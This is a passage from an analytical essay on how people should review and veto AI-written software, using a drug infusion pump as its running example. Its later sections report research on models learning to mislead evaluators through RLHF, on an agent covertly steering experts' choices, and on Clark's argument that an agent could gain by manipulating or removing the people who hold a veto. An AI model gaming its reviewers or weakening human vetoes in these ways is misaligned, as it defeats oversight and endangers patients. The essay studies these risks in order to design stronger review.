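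Each may also rely on the other to do the work. Aghion and Tirole show how this can happen when several superiors have the same goal and share the benefit. Let V be the value of becoming informed, and suppose that reaching a probability E of understanding the release costs a reviewer VE². A single reviewer keeps investigating until the extra benefit, V, equals the extra cost, 2VE, so E = 50%. With two reviewers, each receives half the benefit, and her own effort matters only if the other fails to understand the release. Each therefore stops when

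(1 − E)V/2 = 2VE,

which gives E = 20%. The probability that at least one of them understands the release is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, lower than for the single reviewer. This result depends on the assumed cost and on the builder's effort staying the same. Aghion and Tirole note that several people can monitor better than one when each finds it easy to do a modest amount but very hard to do more.

Giving the two reviewers different responsibilities makes each less tempted to leave the work to the other, because neither can safely assume that the other has covered her part. It also brings in more of the relevant knowledge. A software engineer might notice that the pump saves its running total only every 10 millilitres, while a nurse would know about the spare pumps.

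An accountable executive is a less obvious choice. She can accept residual risk on the company's behalf, and she may find it easier to refuse an impatient customer. But she has many other responsibilities, so she'll probably know less about any one release. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that is how a superior loses real authority. Seniority is also weak protection against pressure, since Lund gave way even though he was a vice-president. For the pump, it seems best to let the engineer and the nurse each reject a release on their own, and to involve an executive only when someone wants to overrule them.

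### Silence, reasons and appeals

The pump software should not be released until both reviewers explicitly approve it. At the end of the Challenger call, silence counted as agreement even though at least two engineers still opposed the launch. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* quotes a complaint from the inquiry that many of those involved had in effect voted "maybe". The speaker wanted a process that required people to take a stand and recorded their positions.

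If silence counts as refusal, a reviewer who is ill or overworked can hold up a repair that patients need. A trained deputy with the same powers solves most of this problem. If the deadline for a decision passes, the decision should go to the deputy. The release should never go out automatically, because a manager could then defeat the veto by keeping the reviewer busy.

The reviewer should have to give a reason for refusing so that the builder knows what to fix. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, guidance written under an older set of rules, required a formal objection to have a sound rationale. It wasn't enough to prefer an alternative or to dislike a decision one could still accept. But a company should take care not to demand proof. Boisjoly had a failure mechanism and physical evidence but no estimate of the risk, so a rule that required a number would have excluded his objection.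 The pump's reviewer might write that nobody has tested a change of pump during a power cut, and that she would approve the release after seeing such a test.

Someone also has to be able to overrule the reviewer, since about seven in eight of her rejections were mistaken in the earlier cost example. Whoever hears the appeal should not be responsible for the release date, and the software should stay off the wards until the appeal is decided.

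NASA (2013) traces both its system of technical authority and its protection for dissent to the Columbia board's findings. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) lists separate authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Someone who thinks a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough to need higher-level review can raise a formal dissent, which can go up through successive levels of management to the head of the agency.

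A formal dissent gives the objector a right to a higher-level decision, but not a veto. A technical authority has something closer to a veto. Under the older rules in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, the authority's direction on requirements it had set was binding on the programme, which could accept it or ask for a higher-level review. Under NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, a dispute between the two went up one level in each line of management. Both lines end with NASA's administrator, who is responsible for both safety and schedules. No organisation can completely separate such responsibilities at the top, so the record of who overruled whom matters most there.

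NASA's separation wasn't complete at lower levels either. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* states that nobody can grade their own work, but it allowed a project's engineering authority to also serve as its systems engineering manager under specific provisions. A small pump company may have to make a similar compromise. It could let an engineer from another product review the software, as long as she doesn't review her own code and her pay doesn't depend on the release date.

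NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* required managers to document their decision on an objection, give it to the person who had raised it and keep it in the project's record. That person could then appeal to the next level. If the pump's reviewer is overruled, the record should contain her objection in her own words, the evidence against it, and the name of the executive who accepted the residual risk. She should also be able to speak to that executive directly. On the morning of the Challenger launch, the centre's director heard that the concern had been resolved. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

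The builder should be able to use the same route when it thinks a rejection is mistaken. A second qualified person can examine the software before reading the reviewer's conclusion, which gives the executive an independent opinion. The appeal needs a short deadline to limit the harm from delay. Losing an appeal shouldn't harm the reviewer's pay or position, since even a good reviewer will lose often. If her managers count each overturned rejection against her, she has a reason to approve the next doubtful release.

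## Preparing evidence the reviewer can judge

The pump's reviewer has about four hours for each release. If she spent them all reading code at 200 lines an hour, she would get through about 800 lines. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) recommend reading no faster than that in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and found that developers who reviewed at that rate or slower caught more than half of the defects in their code.

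An AI-written release can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. If the reviewer could reject software only for faults she found by reading the code, she would have no grounds to reject it for anything in the part she hadn't read. She needs evidence that she can judge in the time she has.

### How long the reading would take

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. At busy times about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and he was the only engineer supervising them. After 11 days in May 2026, the Rust version passed the whole test suite on every platform, and he merged it.

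Reading that much code at the recommended rate would take

535,496 ÷ 200 ≈ 2,677 hours.

A reviewer working 20 hours a week would need more than two and a half years. To keep up with the agents, she would have had to read about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night, for all 11 days. This is probably an underestimate, because the change added just over a million lines and anyone checking a translation has to read the original too. Kemerer and Paulk also studied developers reviewing their own programs, which they already understood.

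A team could share the reading, but it would still take many hours. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun by hand, which is 5,400 hours if each works 1,800 hours a year. Reading the agents' translation properly would use up about half of the labour they saved.

Reading faster doesn't solve the problem. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a 1991 study in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, but in only 0.8% at 750. They found about six errors an hour at either speed, so reading five times as many lines uncovered almost no more errors. In one organisation described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), colleagues who inspected code at just over 200 lines an hour found 68% of the defects, while developers who checked their own at over 700 found 14%. The two groups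 differed in more than speed, but Kemerer and Paulk found that speed mattered even after they allowed for developers' ability.

Careful reading also has limits. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, cites research at Microsoft suggesting that everyday reviews rarely catch deep logic errors and are more useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. This is compatible with Kemerer and Paulk's result, because they studied a disciplined procedure and counted defects of every kind. But it should concern the pump maker, whose most dangerous fault was an error of meaning in code that looked ordinary.

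Sumner relied on an existing test suite with more than a million assertions, or individual checks, rather than trying to read all the code. For each change, at least two more copies of Claude saw only the new code and had instructions to find reasons it was wrong. He checked that these AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and he read a lot of the code himself beside the original. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

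Even so, the translation introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. In one, a line that checked for errors also added a file to a list the program needed. Rust omits that kind of check from the builds users receive, so in those builds the file never reached the list. Debugging builds kept the check and worked correctly. The original and translated lines look almost identical, so a person comparing them could easily have missed the difference.

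Sumner reports that his team has fixed all 19 and that the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the project looking successful. A translation is also unusually easy to review this way, because the old program shows what the new one should do. If an agent adds a new feature to the pump, there is no earlier version of that feature to check it against.

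### Review at a company that doubled its output

Few teams will produce half a million lines of code in 11 days, but ordinary growth in output can also overwhelm reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

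The company reached its target in the tenth month. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

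Reviewers at the company commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes without a comment quadrupled. For every 100 changes at the start, about 39 received a written comment and 61 did not. By the end, there were 310 changes for every original 100, of which about 65 received a comment and 245 did not. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so these figures don't show how many changes nobody examined.

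The effect on quality is unclear. He and colleagues found that the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures miss many defects and incidents. A company undoes a change only after someone notices the harm and traces it to the software. If a pump's software caused a double dose and a nurse blamed a colleague, the pump maker's records would not show the fault.

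The company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see smaller increases in output. Open-source records show a similar problem among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. For developers running fleets of agents, the figure was below 30%. But it was only about 50% for the same kind of developer in early 2024, before these agents were in use, so the agents can't explain the whole difference.

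In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. This can save hours, provided the AI's explanation doesn't come from the model that built the software.

### Agreeing what to demonstrate before anyone writes code

Sion and April propose that the human reviewer examine evidence about the code instead of the code. Their process starts with a verification contract, which lists the requirements to be demonstrated before release. For each requirement, the contract states one or more guarantees, which are claims that a test could show to be false, and the evidence needed to support each guarantee. An agent may draft the contract, but a person must approve it before the builder starts, so the builder can't adjust the claims to suit what it has built. The structure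 resembles the assurance cases used in certification.

For the nurses' requirement that an interruption never adds to the dose, the pump's contract might look like this:

| Guarantee | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| After a power cut at any point, the patient receives no more than the prescribed dose | A scale weighs the fluid from a real pump after cuts at 200 random volumes |
| The same holds after several cuts | The scale test, with up to five cuts in one infusion |
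| The same holds on every model still in use | Both tests again on each model, including the oldest |
| **Open question** | What should happen if a nurse moves the drug to a spare pump? |

The reviewer can read the contract in a few minutes, even if the program is long, because the contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks. The amount of evidence can depend on how much harm a fault could do. Sion and April would accept a few worked examples for a tool that formats text, but for code that controls access rights they would want tests that catch every deliberately broken copy of the access check.

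Next, a separate agent, the verifier, writes tests from the specification and the approved contract. It starts in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation, notes or tests. It can see which commands the software accepts but not the code, so it can't pick up the builder's misreading of "delivered" from the code.

Once these tests are final, the verifier may read the code and add more. It might notice that the program treats very small volumes differently and test those, or use mutation analysis to find weak tests. It can't change the original tests. It also can't repair the program, because it would then have its own work to defend.

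When a test fails, the builder receives a counterexample that describes what the verifier did, what happened and which guarantee was broken. For the faulty pump, the counterexample would be that the power failed at 47 millilitres and the patient received 107 when the limit was 100. The builder doesn't see the test, which makes it harder to write a program that merely satisfies the tests. The builder could still add a special rule for a power cut at 47 millilitres, so the verifier runs all the tests again after each repair. The exchange stops after a fixed number of rounds, and the report lists any guarantee that still fails as violated.

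### Reading the assurance report

In Sion and April's payment example, a customer's device resends the request because the reply doesn't arrive in time, and the verifier finds two payments on record. Their sample report marks the requirement as violated and lists the sequence of events so that anyone can repeat it. It marks the rule that users can read only their own documents as verified, because every test passed and the tests caught all the deliberately broken access checks. After the builder fixes the ordinary retry, the report no longer marks anything as violated, but it still lists simultaneous retries on different servers as not verified. The reviewer can therefore see that some customers might still pay twice, which a list of passed checks would not show.

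Developers seem to want this kind of information. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 860 Microsoft developers, who wanted AI tools to show where their output came from and how uncertain it was. They also wanted earlier warnings about quality and explicit limits on what the tools could do. These are stated preferences at one company, and don't show that people make better decisions when they have the information. Sion and April likewise leave it to future work to establish whether their report improves human release decisions.

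### What the experiment measured

Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier finds more faults than the builder's own tests. They used three small Python services, for documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Models from Mistral and Qwen, which took no other part in the comparison, wrote the booking and loan services to reduce the researchers' influence. The three services contained 46 seeded faults in total. Each fault was a small edit to a correct program, and the tests visible to the builder did not catch it.

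Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times, producing 15 programs. The researchers compared the model's own tests with those of a two-phase verifier, which ran on either the same model in a fresh context or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They also recorded how often a rule blocking release after any failed test would have stopped these programs.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Correct programs blocked |
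|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0 of 15 |
| A two-phase verifier, same model | 95.4% | 14 of 15 |
| A two-phase verifier, another provider's model | 85.1% | 4 of 15 |

The improvement from 85.1% to 95.4% came from a minority of the faults. The same-model verifier did better than the builder on 11, worse on one, and equally well on the other 34. There was no difference between them on the equipment-loans service. Most of the verifier's success came from the tests it wrote before seeing the code. Only those tests caught the fault in 27 cases, only the tests it added afterwards did in seven, and both sets did in 186.

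Using another provider's model brought no improvement over the builder's own tests. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task, so a different model could still be worth having. But the result suggests that a pump maker should start with a fresh context and measure whether a second provider adds anything before paying for one.

In 91% of runs, a verifier writing tests from the specification also raised at least one question that the specification left open. But no verifier raised the open question in Sion and April's own sample contract, which is whether an administrator may read everyone's documents. An agent that drafts the pump's contract might similarly omit the question of spare pumps, so the nurse should add her own questions before anyone approves the contract.

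The blocked programs in the table were all false rejections, and most resulted from a fault in the researchers' test harness, the software that runs the tests. Some tests were meant to run repeatedly with different inputs, but the harness ran them with no inputs, so they failed on every program, including the reference version. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. In one case the builder correctly explained the problem and did not change its program. Sion and April sensibly conclude that a reviewer should see which results the builder disputes, and why.

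After the researchers repaired the harness, the same-model verifier still blocked eight of the 15 correct programs, although only 0.7% of its tests were truly wrong. A rule that blocks a release after any failure is very sensitive to a few bad tests. If each of 100 tests independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%.

Some of the remaining failures concerned behaviour that the specification didn't define, such as whether to accept passwords containing characters the system can't encode. Even when the researchers counted only valid tests, the rule blocked two correct programs, both over such passwords. A person can resolve that kind of dispute quickly if she sees the behaviour the test requires next to the specification.

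Every final program in the experiment was correct, so the study couldn't measure how many bad releases the process would stop. It measured detection only on seeded faults, which the verifier may catch more easily than the builder's own mistakes. The verifiers also received the specification directly, and the study never produced a contract or a report. It supports using a separate verifier on small programs. The rest of the proposal is plausible, but nobody has tested it in this way.

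### When a reassuring result is wrong

Even a well-designed report depends on the checks behind it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) followed a healthcare platform, built by coding agents, that helped a practice with notes, scheduling and payroll. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering. Other agents reviewed the changes in fresh contexts, and nothing reached the live system without her approval. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

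She could test a scheduling page on a private copy of the system. She could not test the backups directly, so she relied on monitors, several of which were misleading. The monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that anyone could restore the data. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so a missing check did not affect the score.

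The same calculation could hide a serious fault in the pump. Suppose the contract calls for 200 power cuts and the report has results for 180, all passes. Leaving out the missing 20 gives a pass rate of 100%, while including them in the total gives 90%. The missing tests may be the most important, because a power cut that crashes the pump could prevent the test from returning a result. Sion and April's harness made the opposite mistake by counting tests it couldn't run as failures. A report should list "did not run" separately from passes and failures.

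The most damaging incident at the practice began when a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. Ferris and Bonilla identify four recurring concerns in these incidents, and a reviewer can turn them into questions about any result that passes every automated check.

| Question | What went wrong at the practice | What the pump's reviewer should look for |
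|---|---|---|
| Did the check observe the outcome itself? | Monitors watched steps in the backup process | The weight of the fluid, and not only the total in memory |
| What shows that it ran? | An audit stopped without reporting a failure | A dated record of the test on the exact build awaiting release |
| Are any results missing? | Missing checks disappeared from the pass rate | 200 results for 200 planned power cuts |
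| What happens automatically if the result is wrong? | A monitor kept repairing work that wasn't broken | A pass goes into the report but can't release the software |

The operator also checked her tests by having agents recreate a failure and confirm that the test for it then failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. The pump maker could do the same by putting back the program that saves its total only every 10 millilitres and running the power-cut test on it. If the test still passes, its pass on the new version isn't evidence that the fault is fixed.

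This is a single case, and the operator helped design the arrangement she described. The study doesn't show that her system had fewer defects than it would have had otherwise, or that it was secure. It is much stronger evidence that checks can fail in these ways, because the project records document the failures.

The reviewer should still read the code that could hurt someone. Suppose 600 lines of the pump's software read or write the delivered dose. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take three of her four hours, leaving one for the contract and the report. If that isn't enough, she needs more time or smaller releases. Those 600 lines include the one that saves the total every 10 millilitres. If all the tests took their totals from the pump's memory, reading that line might be her only chance of finding the fault.

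## Making the decision and handling resubmission

The pump's reviewer now has the contract, the assurance report and the riskiest code. The order in which she reads them matters, because the builder's conclusion can colour everything she reads afterwards. A sensible order is:

1. Read the requirement and a description of the change, but not the test results or any AI reviewer's verdict. Write down what the software should do, how it could hurt someone, a provisional decision, and what evidence would change it.
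2. Open the assurance report and start with whatever it lists as not verified, partially verified or not run.
3. Pick the claim that patients' safety depends on most and spend a fixed part of the time trying to break it.
4. Compare the findings with the note from step 1, explain any change of mind, and choose an outcome.

She has four outcomes to choose from.

| Outcome | When it fits | For the pump |
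|---|---|---|
| Accept | She can explain the evidence for every guarantee | The software goes to all wards |
| Accept with limits | The evidence covers some uses, and something can enforce the boundary | Only the newest model receives it |
| Return for evidence | Nothing shows a fault, but a result that matters is missing | Someone reruns the 20 power cuts that gave no result |
| Reject | The software or its specification has to change | The builder corrects how the pump counts the dose |

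Returning software for evidence keeps it off the wards just as a rejection does, but the builder knows that a measurement may be enough to get it approved. A limit on how the software is used needs technical enforcement, because a nurse on a busy ward may never see a warning in the release notes.

### Why she writes her view down first

Writing code tests a programmer's understanding, because someone who doesn't understand unfamiliar code usually can't change it successfully. Reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed its checks involves no such test, as spinellis.gr's *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out. People also tend to overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices, such as can openers, and a reviewer may overestimate her understanding of code in the same way. If she tries to write down how the pump calculates the remaining dose and gets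 stuck, she isn't ready to approve the change.

Urging reviewers to be more vigilant is unlikely to be enough. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of research showing that people miss problems the automation fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and novices made these errors, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented them. People monitored automation worst when other tasks competed for their attention, as they do for a reviewer with a queue of releases.

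Changing the order of work seems to help more. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed bad advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a pump maker should expect reviewers to find the first step annoying.

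Research on programmers suggests the same danger. The controlled study of code security that Ghanem cites is Perry, Srivastava, Kumar and Boneh's *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* Of its 47 participants, those who trusted the assistant less and reworked their prompts more produced fewer vulnerabilities. The assistant ran on an early OpenAI Codex model, so the study is weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is now.

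The experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2025) is closer to the pump reviewer's job, although it tested AI-written reviews rather than AI-written software. In it, 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an AI's review as a starting point. Those who started from the AI's review concentrated on the places it had flagged. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. This is a good reason for the reviewer to choose where to look before reading the AI's findings.

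Skill offers limited protection against the errors that automated aids can cause. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports other experiments in which researchers gave 3,132 people deliberately wrong AI suggestions on hard questions and always let them answer "I don't know". Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped.

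### The trial behind the 86% figure

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who authorise an AI company's most consequential decisions may approve what its AI agents propose without scrutinising it. The paper cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent covertly favoured.

In that trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out causes from data) to analyse an advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. Each worked with Anthropic's Claude Code and faced four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute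 folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

If the agent had had no influence, participants would have agreed with it about half the time. Either option was reasonable, so the 86% is not an error rate, and the trial can't show how often a reviewer would approve dangerous software. It does show that an agent can sway people's decisions when the evidence doesn't favor one option. A pump release involves several decisions of this kind, including which drugs and pumps to test.

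The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54% of participants recommended expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it didn't. The main analysis put the effect at 17 percentage points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.069, so a result at least that strong would occur about 7% of the time if the agent had no effect. But in an exploratory analysis, the options assigned to the agent predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An agent that chooses how to measure the pump's dose may similarly have a strong influence on whether the pump passes.

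Participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to write down their view first, so these figures don't measure the effect of the pump reviewer's note. The note would at least show if the reviewer changed their mind. In the trial, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

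The research team registered its analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which makes the plan somewhat less convincing. The trial also doesn't support working without AI. Three of the 50 participants made serious errors, compared with six of 11 analysts who worked alone, although those 11 had chosen to do so and had less experience. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the researchers suggest that agents present the strongest arguments for both sides or ask for the person's view first. The pump's AI reviewer could do both by waiting for the human reviewer's note and then making the best case for refusing and the best case for releasing.

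### Grounds for refusing

A refusal is legitimate when the reviewer identifies a way the release could cause harm, or a reason nobody could control that harm, and tells the builder what would resolve the problem.

| Ground | For the pump | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is wrong | The specification ignores spare pumps | A corrected specification that its owner approves |
| Nobody modelled part of the environment | Older pumps lose their memory in a power cut | Tests on those pumps |
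| Nobody can explain the evidence | A failing dose test starts to pass, though nobody changed the dose code | An explanation that correctly predicts another result |
| Nobody can maintain the code | No engineer can trace how the pump calculates a dose | Simpler code, or an engineer who can defend it |
| There is no safe way back | The old software misreads doses that the new version saved | A successful test of restoring the old version |

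Maintainability is the most debatable of these. Code that nobody understands may deliver every dose correctly today, and an agent might maintain it better than a person could. The reviewer has a stronger reason to refuse if nobody independent of the builder could find and correct a fault before it harmed patients, even if the current version works.

AI authorship alone is not grounds for rejecting the software, and neither is a preference for another design that would be no safer.

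### Who has to prove what

Two reviewers who agree on the evidence can still decide differently when it is inconclusive. One might reject the pump software unless the builder shows it is safe, while the other might accept it unless someone shows it is defective.

Nobody can show that software is completely safe, so the stricter rule, taken literally, would block every release, including repairs. But accepting software unless someone proves a defect rewards builders for skipping tests that might reveal one. It also puts the reviewer in the same position as Thiokol's engineers. The builder can usually run a missing test more easily than the reviewer can, which is a reason to make the builder supply the evidence.

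How strong that evidence must be depends on the harm on each side. Let q be the probability, given everything the reviewer knows, that the release contains a harmful defect. As before, L is the number of patients such a defect would harm, and D the number the delay would harm. Releasing the software harms qL patients on average, while refusing it harms D. She should refuse when

qL > D, or q > D/L.

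If a defect would harm 40 patients and the delay would harm two, the threshold for rejecting the release is 2/40, or 5%. The reviewer can then reject software that is probably sound, as long as the chance of a harmful defect is above 5%. If a defect would do no more harm than the delay, the threshold is 100%, which means accepting the release unless someone proves it defective. Requiring proof that the software is sound is the other extreme, a threshold of 0%.

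If the old pump software would instead injure 30 patients during the delay, the threshold rises to 75%, so even a doubtful repair could be worth releasing. The reviewer should first ask whether warning the wards would prevent some of those injuries. The builder should have to support every guarantee in the contract for an ordinary pump release, but for an urgent repair it should have to show that patients would be safer with the new version than with the old one.

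An experienced reviewer may also feel uneasy about a release without being able to say why. Whether this should count depends on how well her unease has predicted defects in the past. Suppose 1% of releases are defective, and she feels uneasy about 30% of the defective ones and 5% of the sound ones. Her unease then raises the chance of a defect to

(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 5.7%,

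which is just above the 5% threshold. If she feels uneasy about 20% of sound releases, the figure is only about 1.5%.

Few reviewers will have a record long enough to calculate this. Unease also gives the builder nothing to fix, and it could simply be a dislike of AI-written code. But a reviewer who is pressed to explain her unease immediately may invent a reason. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement.

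A reviewer who feels uneasy about a release but can't explain why should be able to hold it for a day or two, but not reject it. During the hold, she can run an extra test, read more of the code, or ask a colleague to look at it without telling them what worries her. If she still can't name a possible harm or a missing piece of evidence, the hold should end.

### What happens when the builder tries again

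Because agents work so quickly, a refusal may only be the start of a series of attempts. Suppose a reviewer misses a particular defect 20% of the time, and each review is independent of the others. The chance that the defect gets through at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that the defect gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

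A builder agent that makes harmless edits and resubmits will benefit from the reviewer's off days, even if it doesn't intend to.

Real reviews are not independent. A reviewer who has found a defect will look for it again, which lowers the builder's chances. If she misses it because of a gap in her knowledge, it will get through on the first attempt. But repeated exposure could make her more lenient. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) found that 57 researchers later rated the same research idea 0.61 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. If something similar raised the pump reviewer's miss rate by five percentage points per attempt, from 20% on the first to 40% on the fifth, the defect would have an 84% chance of getting through within five attempts.

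A release that passes on its second attempt also deserves less trust than one that passes on its first. In the earlier cost example, 1% of changes are defective, and the reviewer rejects 70% of those and 5% of the sound ones. A change that she approves on first review therefore has about a 0.3% chance of being defective. If she rejects a change and then approves it, unaltered, in an independent second review, the chance is about 4.3%, or 13 times as high. Her approval shouldn't cancel the earlier rejection unless something has addressed the reason for it.

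The most effective remedy is to turn each refusal into a requirement and write a test for it. If the reviewer rejects the pump because a power cut at 47 millilitres leads to an overdose, a scale test with power cuts at many volumes should run on every later version, so that she doesn't have to catch the same fault again. The builder should also have to state what it changed and which part of the refusal the change addresses. Some of the new tests, like the verifier's, should stay hidden from the builder.

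A limit on resubmissions caps how many versions the reviewer has to judge. For example, after two refusals on the same ground, a pump maker could require a person to investigate why the agent keeps failing before it submits again. The company should count refusals for each unresolved problem, or the builder could reset the count by renaming the change. The limit doesn't stop a builder that has an AI model imitating the reviewer from privately testing thousands of versions on that model and submitting the one she is most likely to approve.

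A second reviewer helps if her judgement adds to the first reviewer's instead of replacing it. Suppose each independently misses the defect 20% of the time and both must approve. The defect then has a 4% chance of getting through on a single attempt and about an 18% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. If the builder may instead choose a new reviewer after each refusal, the chance over five attempts is the original 67%. The earlier refusal should therefore stand until the reviewer who made it withdraws it or an appeal overturns it.

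### When approval becomes the goal

Records of past approvals and refusals could be used to train a better coding agent. If the training rewards approval alone, though, it rewards the agent for making its defects harder to notice as well as for making fewer of them, because both raise its approval rate.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to produce answers that human evaluators prefer. The evaluators had only a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models convinced them more often but did not get more answers right. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests.

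The models were small by current standards and the evaluators were rushed, so the size of the effect may differ for a pump maker. Even so, anyone who wants an agent to learn from refusals should turn the refusals into requirements and keep the reviewer's verdict out of the agent's reward.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a more general argument that a capable agent could have a reason to weaken human vetoes whatever its goal. Let X* be how fully the agent expects to achieve its goal if nobody ever intervenes, v the probability that someone does, and L the average loss to the goal when that happens. The agent can then expect to achieve

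X* − vL.

As long as L is positive, the agent benefits from a lower v. Reducing the chance of a refusal from 20% to 5% would gain it 0.15L. It would have an incentive to do this if the gain outweighed the effort and the risk of provoking a harsher response. Clark lists four ways an agent might respond to a veto: comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the veto, or remove them.

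For the argument to hold, the agent must have consistent preferences and maximise the expected achievement of its goal. The goal must take time to achieve, stay unchanged throughout, and not itself require people to survive and do well. The comparison also holds fixed people's ability to intervene, the resources they provide and the harm that different interventions do. Most importantly, the agent must treat its goal as settled, by which Clark means that it sees no value in being corrected about the goal or its own mistakes. Clark accepts that these conditions together make the conclusion nearly true by definition.

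More surprisingly, an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare may still have a reason to influence how people use their veto, even though it has no reason to remove the people it is meant to serve. If the goal of the pump's agent were the total welfare of 100,000 patients and two reviewers, misleading the reviewers would directly harm only two of those 100,002 people. That harm might be too small to deter the agent if it predicted that fewer refusals would help many patients. The argument fails if the goal forbids manipulating anyone, or if everyone is worse off when the veto becomes meaningless. The agent would also have no incentive to influence the reviewers if refusals were so rare that doing so wasn't worth the effort.

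Clark acknowledges that people dispute how many real systems treat their goals as settled, so the argument identifies an incentive and doesn't predict how a coding agent will behave. An agent whose goal is for the pump to deliver the right dose can value a refusal because it reveals a mistake, while a refusal is only a loss to an agent whose sole goal is approval. Training on approvals could therefore move an agent closer to the case Clark worries about.

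### A decision about the dose limit

Suppose several hospitals ask the pump maker to raise the maximum dose from 100 to 120 millilitres. Some patients need 120, and nurses currently give it as two infusions. The agent changes the limit and updates the tests. The new software accepts every whole number up to 120, rejects 121 and passes all its automated checks. The figures are invented.

The engineer reviewing the release reads the request first, without opening the report. She notes that the pump will now accept all entries from 101 to 120, which the old limit blocked. She provisionally decides to return the software until she has evidence of why nurses made those entries.

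She then opens the report, which lists power cuts after the first 100 millilitres as not verified because the existing tests stop there. A test engineer runs 50 such cuts on each model in use, and the scale shows no overdose.

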